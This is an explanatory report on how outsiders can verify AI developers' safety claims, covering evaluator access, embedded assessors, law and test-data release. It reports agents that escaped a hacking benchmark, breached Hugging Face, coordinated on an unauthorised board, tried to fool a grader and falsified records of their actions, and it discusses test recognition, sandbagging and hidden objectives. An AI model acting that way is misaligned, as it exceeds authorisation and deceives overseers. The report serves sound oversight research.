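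The thresholds are still hard to connect to a score. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, one way for a model to reach the Critical level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The definition does not specify how many systems count as "many" or what test result would show that a model can do this.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed thresholds. *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that since February 2026 the company's policy has put more weight on overall assessments of risk, which it publishes in regular Risk Reports. An overall assessment can draw on more evidence than a fixed threshold, but outsiders have a harder time telling what result would have changed it.

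Some claims also depend on earlier ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic points out that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk (risk from the model's own unwanted behaviour). If Anthropic was wrong about Fable 5, the comparison offers less reassurance about Opus 5. In a later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents during hacking tests had made it less certain, not because a model had crossed a benchmark threshold.

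Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore thinks companies and outside investigators should concentrate on producing and publishing more evidence.

### When a model recognises the test

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. Chance can't explain a difference that large unless the test was very small. But if OpenAI ran 100 cases, a 0% result would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. Readers can also learn little about real use from the result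 if Astra behaved well because it recognised the test.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, raises this objection to a similar test, in which OpenAI hid a second target in the software around some very hard hacking problems. When it revised Astra's system card, OpenAI also warned that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. It advised reading the results alongside its findings on whether the model recognises tests.

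An experiment by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, shows why a score can't settle a safety claim. Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that a high score might cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. A model trying to avoid those outcomes would answer some questions wrongly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a third, so there was almost no sign of sandbagging.

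Apollo then read the model's reasoning. In 52% of the samples with the warning and 0% of the comparison samples, it found at least moderate signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested. The warning itself had probably made the model suspicious. A model that never sandbags would score 100%, but so would one that sandbags only when it thinks nobody is checking. The reasoning doesn't show which kind of model GPT-5.5 is, but the signs of suspicion make its perfect score weaker evidence that it never sandbags. Forkast reports that Apollo later found signs of test recognition in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. That is not necessarily an improvement on 52%, because the tests and settings may have differed.

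Models can also recognise a test without saying so in their output. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model seems largely able to distinguish tests from real use in its internal activity. The effects on its behaviour have been modest so far. To measure such effects, a tester can run each task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one that looks like ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 200 runs of the first version and in 10 of 200 runs of the second. The overall rate of 2.5% would not show that all the misbehaviour happened when the model had less reason to suspect a test.

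Outsiders can try such pairs on a released model, but with a closed one they can observe little besides its behaviour. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo Research access to reasoning in its evaluations since GPT-5. Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that models' recognition of tests increasingly affects evaluations that rely on outputs alone, especially those that look for deception.

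### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own agents were responsible. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with reduced safeguards to measure what they could do, when they left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

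OpenAI gave a fuller account in August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI also disclosed that agents had begun exchanging such messages during training in May. One of its teams noticed some of this activity late that month, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July had not understood its significance.

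The agents believed that ExploitGym's grader would check how they had found each answer, and many kept looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version checked only the answer, which many agents had already found by a shortcut, so all this effort gained them nothing on the test. An outsider who saw only the final score would have had no reason to suspect a break-in.

OpenAI also invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate as outside researchers. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits and agreed to answer seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions,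 how they worked together and whether the benchmark contributed to their behaviour. The agreed scope excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards were and whether the breach was part of a wider pattern.

The investigators could not query the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore could not test whether the model would have done something worse in other circumstances, which was also outside the scope of their investigation. They did receive about 1,300 transcripts with the full reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

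The transcripts also led to a different explanation of the agents' goal. OpenAI first said the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, and its August account still called looking up solutions a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the grader worked, since many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. Outsiders can't determine which explanation is right without reading the transcripts.

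At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of that sample, OpenAI gave them a larger set, found with a simple search for agents that had used the board. To check how complete this set was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

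Even this evidence had faults. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified records of some of their own actions. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious experiment, but they couldn't rule out subtler falsification. Many transcripts were also far too long to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors that took the investigators some time to catch, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

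OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it supplied about $400,000 worth of free model use and could remove non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so Wijk and colleagues paraphrased other passages. They said that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their findings.

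A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that the investigation was not independent, since OpenAI could remove material and refuse access next time. That is a good reason to be cautious about what the report leaves out, but a weaker reason to doubt the findings it includes, many of which are unflattering to OpenAI and come with quotations and a description of the method. Cotra argues that the report contains enough evidence for careful readers to interpret it about as well as the investigators can.

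*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) calls this the only external investigation of the breach and says the breach did not trigger any mandatory reporting. California's law on frontier models requires developers to report critical safety incidents but defines them narrowly.

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed in the summer of 2026 that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an August editorial in *Science*, Thorsten Holz credited the three companies for coming forward but argued that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. That is slightly overstated for the OpenAI case, because Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. But Hugging Face could not have discovered the messages that agents exchanged during OpenAI's training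 runs, or learned that OpenAI's staff had seen some of them weeks before the attack.

Outsiders can sometimes check a claim about an unreleased model without access to it. Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful* gives the example of an OpenAI model that solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Anyone can download the proofs and have a computer check them within minutes. Outsiders have no such way to check a claim that a model can't help with an attack.

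## Who gets deeper access, and how much it helps

A developer that won't publish its test records can still let chosen researchers query a model before release, examine the model's internals or read transcripts in the developer's offices. These researchers can learn more than other outsiders, though how much more depends on what they are looking for. Everyone else may learn only their conclusions.

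### Structured access

Toby Shevlane proposed the idea in *Structured Access* (2022) as a compromise between publishing a model's weights and keeping the model private. The developer keeps the model on its servers and lets people use it through an interface that restricts what they can do. The interface must also stop users from copying or modifying the model, because someone with the weights can remove the restrictions.

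Shevlane mainly wanted to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them, but an interface built for that purpose also limits researchers. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager considered what access different research methods need. A researcher who wants to know whether a model answers dangerous questions only needs to query it. To find out whether safety training removed an ability or merely hid it, the researcher may need to fine-tune the model or use a version without that training. Studying how abilities change with model size requires several models from one family. Researchers also need basic facts, such as which version of a model they are using.

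Ordinary commercial interfaces offer little of this, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't supply logprobs for their strongest models. Bucknall and Trager therefore proposed a separate research interface with more functions than customers get.

### What queries alone can miss

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for giving auditors more than query access. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so finding no fault is weak evidence that there is none. If somebody has trained a model to misbehave whenever it sees a certain phrase, tests that leave out the phrase won't reveal the problem. An auditor who can only query the system also can't tell whether the model refused a request or a safety filter blocked it, which matters if users can get around the filter. A developer that knows the test questions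 can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

White-box access gives an auditor better ways to search for prompts that make a model fail. Gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output, can guide the search. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using an open-weight model's gradients to generate prompts, then trying them on the closed models.

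An auditor with access to a model's internal activations can also look for information there. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. Queries can only add examples in which it did or didn't do so. With the activations, the auditor could train a classifier to detect whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier could do this, the model would probably not be adapting its answers in this way. The argument is weaker in practice, because one classifier's failure may only mean that the auditor needed a better one.

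Casper and colleagues add a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers information such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's internal test results. Those results are the most direct way to check a published score.

Companies have argued the opposite. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave testing inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

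An experiment at Anthropic gave some support to the case for deeper access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting known flaws in the programs that score a model's answers during training. They asked four teams that didn't know the objective to look for anything worrying. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective. The fourth could only query the model through an interface and did not find it.

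Four teams are too few to measure the size of the effect. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result can't show how much they would have found without the training data. Outsiders who download an open-weight model usually don't have its training data.

Casper and colleagues argue that companies can give auditors deeper access while limiting the risk that secrets leak. Auditors can run white-box methods through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights, or work in a secure room at the company. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear facilities on a similar basis. Auditors can also sign confidentiality agreements, as they do in finance. A company's own staff may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI developers regularly hire researchers from one another.

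### Three levels of access for evaluators

"External evaluation" can mean anything from a few days of queries to months with a company's records. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access so that companies and evaluators can say which they mean. Each level includes everything in the one before.

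| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Queries before release, the raw reasoning text, versions from different points in training, a version without safety training, and the option to switch off safety filters | Fine-tuning, control over how the software picks tokens, logprobs, and the filters' responses | Activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning towards a goal of the evaluator's choice, and full access to the filters |
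| The developer's own tests | Statements about the results, including any that conflict | A detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Training and setup | Topics included in or excluded from the training data, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the model's tools | Settings used when the model runs | A breakdown of the training data and the design of the agent scaffold |
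| Safeguards | A list, with their design and measured performance | Nothing further | The thresholds at which filters act, and the data used in safety training |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

Even Level 1 gives evaluators much more than customers get, including the raw reasoning text and a version of the model without safety training. But the developer's own transcripts appear only at Level 3, so an evaluator at Level 2 could fine-tune a model and still not know which questions the model had missed in the published test. Charnock and colleagues reserve transcripts for Level 3 because the transcripts may contain hazardous details or reveal weaknesses in the safeguards. That concern applies much less to a mathematics test than to a test about pathogens.

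A company's statement about its internal results can give very little information. When METR evaluated a model for OpenAI, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. METR could pass that assurance on, but neither METR nor its readers could learn from it what OpenAI's tests had shown.

Evaluators often get less time than even Level 1 allows. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In that time, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they can seldom design new ones or rerun those that failed for technical reasons.

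Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer Level 2 now without much risk. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. But they drew up the levels from public information, so they may have missed private arrangements.

They also doubt that one kind of access can replace another. For instance, a backdoor may be very hard to find through queries even if the evaluator has read all the documentation. They allow for partial exceptions, such as logprobs making up for a short deadline by reducing the number of samples needed.

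### More access compared with more queries

Goyal and colleagues tested these trade-offs in three simulated audits, which they published in November 2026. In each one the auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained on examples with known answers. They varied three resources:

- how far into the audited model the probe could see, starting with the final output, then the scores or probabilities behind it, then the hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), beginning with the one nearest the output;
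- how many queries or transcripts the probe had;
- how large the probe was, as a measure of the auditor's computing power.

They ran every combination 64 times.

The first audit measured a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers for it. The second audit used another 1,500 small classifiers to test whether the probe could detect a dishonest developer that answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. The third tested whether the probe could tell lies from honest replies by four open-weight language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters.

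The fairness-gap audit succeeded if its error was small. The other two audits used AUROC, which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie (or manipulated answer) a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

| Audit | More queries | A larger probe | Deeper access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Error fell by 0.04 to 0.10, with medium or large probes | Error fell by 0.02 to 0.10 | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 |
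| Manipulated answers | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helped, except with the smallest probes | AUROC rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
| Lies | AUROC rose by 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | AUROC rose by at most 0.035 | AUROC rose by 0.13 with the first visible hidden layer, and by 0.01 or less with each further one |

Simple arithmetic explains most of the fairness result. Suppose a model approves loans for 60% of one group and 45% of another, a gap of 15 percentage points. With 50 queries per group, the standard error of the gap is about 10 points, and with 1,000 per group it is about 2. The gap is in the outputs, so looking inside the model adds little. For this kind of question, Google's 2021 view is still fairly accurate.

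An aggregate score is an average over a model's outputs, so an outsider who can ask the model enough questions under the right settings should be able to check the score without seeing the weights.

That assumes the answers come from the model. Cen and Alur argued that an auditor who queries a system can be certain of this, but the second audit does not make that assumption. A probe given only the final prediction did no better than guessing, no matter how many queries or how much computing power it had. It did better when given more of the calculation. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a developer would find it harder to fake many layers of activations consistently than to change one output.

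In the lie-detection audit, auditors could partly make up for limited access with more transcripts. The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. The benefit of access also depended on the model. Full access raised AUROC by 0.21 on Mistral, where a probe that saw only the text of the replies did badly, but by 0.08 on Gemma, where that probe did well. An access rule based on tests of one model could therefore be too strict or too lax for another.

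The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies they weren't trained on. They were trained on cases where somebody instructed the model to deceive. With full access and all the data, their average AUROC was 0.99 on such lies and 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, in which a model changed its answer because a request seemed harmful, the probe for Llama scored 0.49, about the same as guessing. Deeper access sometimes made results on that kind worse, probably because the probe had learned details specific to its training examples.

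Even a good lie detector can raise mostly false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose 1% of replies are lies, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of honest replies. Out of 10,000 replies, it would flag 90 lies and 495 honest ones. An auditor who could see inside the model would still have to investigate each flag.

These results are a weak guide to how much access an auditor of a frontier model needs. Two of the three audits used classifiers with only five inputs, and Goyal and colleagues trained the probes on many examples whose right answers they already knew. An auditor of a new model seldom has a set of confirmed lies from that model. A better probe might also do more with the same access. But the experiments are evidence against any general rule that more access is better, and they suggest that regulators should first decide what an audit has to establish.

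### Assessors inside the companies

By late 2026 the largest American developers had begun to let evaluators work inside their offices. OpenAI had been giving outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged external tests of long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. Embedded evaluators can also watch a model develop during training, follow release decisions and talk to staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

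Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership on 18 September, and each company expected to spend at least $1 billion on this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The same week, The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported on a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that set out conditions for such arrangements.

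The hardest negotiations were about publication. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators' staff working inside one company could take its secrets to another. Ideas under discussion included having company employees watch evaluators work and stopping evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

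A third person told Reuters that information a company considers a trade secret can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. For example, readers need to know how much computing power was behind a test result, which competitors would also like to know, to judge whether the elicitation was adequate.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, while it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

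Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and desks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions of sensitive information, but Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, notes that it can't veto METR's reports.

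OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. METR now works with both companies, so a ban on working inside two companies at once could apply only to its individual staff.

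Evaluators' independence depends on money as well as publication rights. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged the problem and said pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator paid by the company has a reason to avoid upsetting it, and even an unpaid evaluator may hold back because it wants the company to give it access again.

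The companies also decide who gets access. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Access also doesn't guarantee that the tests are good. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the state of the science and evaluators' independence.

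### What readers still take on trust

An embedded evaluator can verify a claim by reading the records behind it. Readers of the evaluator's report learn that somebody checked the claim, but they can't repeat the check unless the report includes enough evidence.

METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how large the difference can be. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than the narrow redactions it had described in October. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the information could help other developers move faster.

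METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see where the argument depends on redacted evidence, but not whether they would have drawn the same conclusion from it. According to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. That ambiguity would make it especially useful for a second group to read the evidence.

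An insider can still tell the public things it would not otherwise learn. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its private estimate, but readers couldn't have known how close to two that estimate was.

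An outside review can also show how little evidence a claim rests on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the judgement in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Even if all 16 had given the same answer, the result would have been compatible with up to 17% of similar staff disagreeing, by the calculation used for failed attempts at a hacking test. An embedded evaluator could ask the 16 staff what they meant, which a reader of the report can't do.

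Even when an embedded evaluator confirms a score, readers have to trust that the company showed the evaluator all the relevant runs, not just a selection like the one OpenAI first supplied in the Hugging Face investigation. They must also trust the evaluator's competence and willingness to report bad news. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If an evaluator publishes a test that others can repeat on the released model, readers no longer have to take the evaluator's word for that part of the assessment. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

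### What the law lets officials and researchers see

European officials have the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission request access to a model through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Those experts could learn a great deal, but confidentiality rules limit what they can share.

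The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, offers independent researchers more. It requires signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access and lists at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that this standard requires at least their Level 1, though they concede that the wording leaves room for disagreement. For monitoring after release, the code also calls for signatories to give independent evaluators access to the reasoning text and to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Companies still choose which applicants get access, and the code doesn't entitle evaluators to the records of an earlier test.

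American state laws mostly require developers to produce documents. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and say how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. They must also send the state's emergency services office confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish but must describe and justify the redactions. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements to publish frameworks and report incidents.

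Illinois goes further with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law will give auditors access that they now have to negotiate. None of these state laws gives an ordinary researcher the right to query an unreleased model or to see its answers to a test. By contrast, Europe's Digital Services Act lets vetted social media researchers request data from the largest online platforms.

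### Permission to test a released model

Researchers can run into legal trouble even with a model that anyone can use. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid customers to bypass safeguards, reverse-engineer a model or use its outputs to build a competitor. These rules target attackers and rivals, but they can also cover research. Measuring how often a safeguard fails requires trying to bypass it, and working out a model's numerical precision from its logprobs could count as reverse engineering. The developer may suspend a researcher's account mid-study, perhaps because an automated system flags a safety test as an attack.

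*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that fear of suspension or lawsuits discourages useful work, and proposes two commitments for developers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbour, it would protect their accounts from suspension. Companies already run access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues consider these a poor substitute because a company can favour people who are unlikely to embarrass it.

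A company could reasonably worry that attackers would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting trusted third parties, such as universities, approve researchers in advance, or giving researchers whose accounts are suspended a fair appeal. The legal promise would protect only people who followed the rules, so an attacker who caused harm couldn't rely on it.

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test their models after release. The evaluators must meet conditions such as not misusing personal data and following the company's disclosure policy, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 working days. A researcher who buys access as a customer doesn't clearly have the same protection.

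A safe harbour would make it easier for researchers to challenge a published score by testing the released model, including in ways the developer opposes. It would not give them the developer's transcripts or let them query unreleased models.

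## Ways to release more than a score without releasing everything

Embedded evaluators can read a developer's test records, but everyone else depends on what the developer publishes. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should publish those records by default, whenever law and ethics allow. Each record would contain the question, the input the model actually received, the settings, the response and the score. The proposed format stores the question and the input separately, so a reader comparing two harnesses could see how their prompts differed.

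Official guidance asks for less. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department in the International Network's series on good practice, sets a minimum of five disclosures:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents;
- the method;
- the model version and settings;
- the limits of the results, including statistical uncertainty;
- the evaluator's conflicts of interest.

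The post recommends openness as the default, but its five-part minimum does not include item-level results. An evaluator could therefore meet that minimum by publishing a well-documented average.

### Objections to publishing everything

The most common objection is contamination. The position paper argues that developers can filter known questions out of their training data more easily if they know which questions exist, and that outsiders can check the responses for signs of cheating. Evaluators can also hold some items back and compare scores. If a model scores 90% on 200 public items and 80% on 200 hidden ones of equal difficulty, the gap is 2.8 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. But filtering works only if developers choose to do it. ISED adds that developers can use released items to generate similar training questions, so evaluators would have to withhold a large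 share of a test to reduce the risk substantially. The position paper acknowledges that nobody has yet shown how well its safeguards work.

Some tests contain hazardous material, such as correct answers to questions about making weapons. ISED suggests that evaluators describe how they built and validated such a test, publish some invented examples, and share the real questions only with vetted people who need them. Everyone else has to trust that the real questions measure the danger as well as the examples suggest.

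Privacy is harder to handle. A medical benchmark may contain patient records, and delaying publication doesn't make them less private. The position paper proposes access for registered researchers who accept terms of use, but acknowledges that registration doesn't remove the legal limits on sharing such data.

The paper doesn't answer the objection about trade secrets. Competitors could train their own models on published responses, though a single test would give them few examples. Agents' transcripts can reveal more, including the scaffold's design and the model's raw reasoning. Marks showing whether each answer was right or wrong reveal neither, so developers have a weaker case for withholding them.

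Releasing the responses doesn't require running the model again, because it has already produced them. Somebody still has to convert, check and upload the records, and an archive needs long-term funding. The argument that release takes little extra work is least convincing for sensitive agent tests, because a person may have to read every transcript in full first.

### Partial releases

A developer could give each test item a random code and publish only each model's mark on it. Outsiders could then see on which items one model did better or worse than another. With marks from dozens of models under the same codes, they could also flag suspect items, though they couldn't check a flagged item's answer key without reading the item. Topic labels would let them see whether failures cluster by topic. Success rates over several attempts at each item would be more reliable than marks from a single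 run.

A random sample of transcripts can show whether a common flaw, such as a crashing tool or a leaked answer, affected the score. A developer could prove that it didn't pick the sample by first publishing a hash of every transcript, which is a short code calculated from the file. If anyone edits the file, its hash changes. A public lottery could then decide which transcripts to release. Outsiders would check each released transcript against its hash, and confirm that the number of hashes equals the number of runs. A sample can easily miss rare problems, though. If one run in 200 contains a serious incident, a sample of 75 has only a 31% chance of including one.

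For dangerous tests, an evaluator could release redacted transcripts. It could cut the working attack code from a hacking run but leave the refusals, the error messages and the stage the agent reached. Readers could then work out how many of the failed attempts tested the model's ability, but they couldn't rule out that a deleted passage contained evidence against the developer's conclusion. The evaluator could reduce that doubt by marking the length of each cut and the reason for it, and by having an outside assessor confirm the reasons.

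With delayed release, outsiders can eventually do any analysis that item-level data allows. The position paper suggests publishing items after a fixed period, such as one evaluation cycle, on a schedule announced in advance. The evaluator then needs new questions for the next cycle. But by the time outsiders find a fault, the developer may have released the model and customers may have chosen it.

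A developer could share the records without publishing them by giving them to a trusted party that runs other people's analyses. A researcher would send in a program and receive only a summary, such as the correlation between two models or the share of failures that were refusals. This could answer almost any statistical question, but it is less useful to researchers who don't yet know what they are looking for, because they can't browse the transcripts and notice something odd. Who controls the process also matters. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes an earlier proposal of this kind in which the model's owner had to see and approve all of the auditor's code.

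### How scores leak a private test

A trusted party also reveals a little of the private data each time it answers a question. Someone who can submit answers to a private test often enough can work out the entire answer key from the scores alone.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a participant who answers "yes" to all of them scores 52.0%. The participant changes the first answer to "no" and submits again. If the score rises to 52.1%, the right answer is "no", and if it falls to 51.9%, the right answer is "yes". Repeating this for the other questions reveals the whole answer key after 1,001 submissions. With exact scores, this method takes $n+1$ submissions for a test with $n$ yes-or-no questions. If the organiser returned a mark for each question instead of a total, one submission would be enough.

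A participant can also inflate a score without learning the whole answer key. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attacker who submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept set agrees with the key slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up those small advantages. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random submissions, the combined answers should score about 61%, although the attacker knows nothing about the subject and would score about 50% on new questions.

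Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, limited how often participants could submit. A limit slows both attacks, but it also slows honest participants, and people can get around it by opening several accounts.

Rounding scores gives limited protection. On the 1,000-item test, one changed answer moves the score by 0.1 points, and publishing only whole percentages usually hides that. But an attacker can look for a set of answers that scores just below the point where the rounded score changes. If 504 answers are right, the published score is 50%, and one more right answer makes it 51%, so the effect of a single change is visible again. Rounding doesn't stop the majority-vote attack either unless the steps are at least about as large as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 3.2 points on this test. Two models three points apart could then receive the same published score. Even rounding to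 whole percentages would make the GRIM check useless on a test of 100 or more items, because every whole percentage would be possible.

Blum and Hardt's own method, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the old best again:

$$R_t = \begin{cases} [s_t]_\eta & \text{if } s_t > R_{t-1} + \eta, \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

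Here $s_t$ is the real score of submission $t$, $R_t$ is the published score, $\eta$ is the margin, and the brackets mean rounding to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. If the margin is 2 points and the published best is 70%, a submission that scores 71.5% still shows as 70%, and one that scores 72.4% shows as 72%. An attacker can still find the threshold at which the published score changes, but as soon as a submission crosses it, the threshold rises by 2 points. On a test with 1,000 items, the attacker then needs about 20 more right answers to change the published score again.

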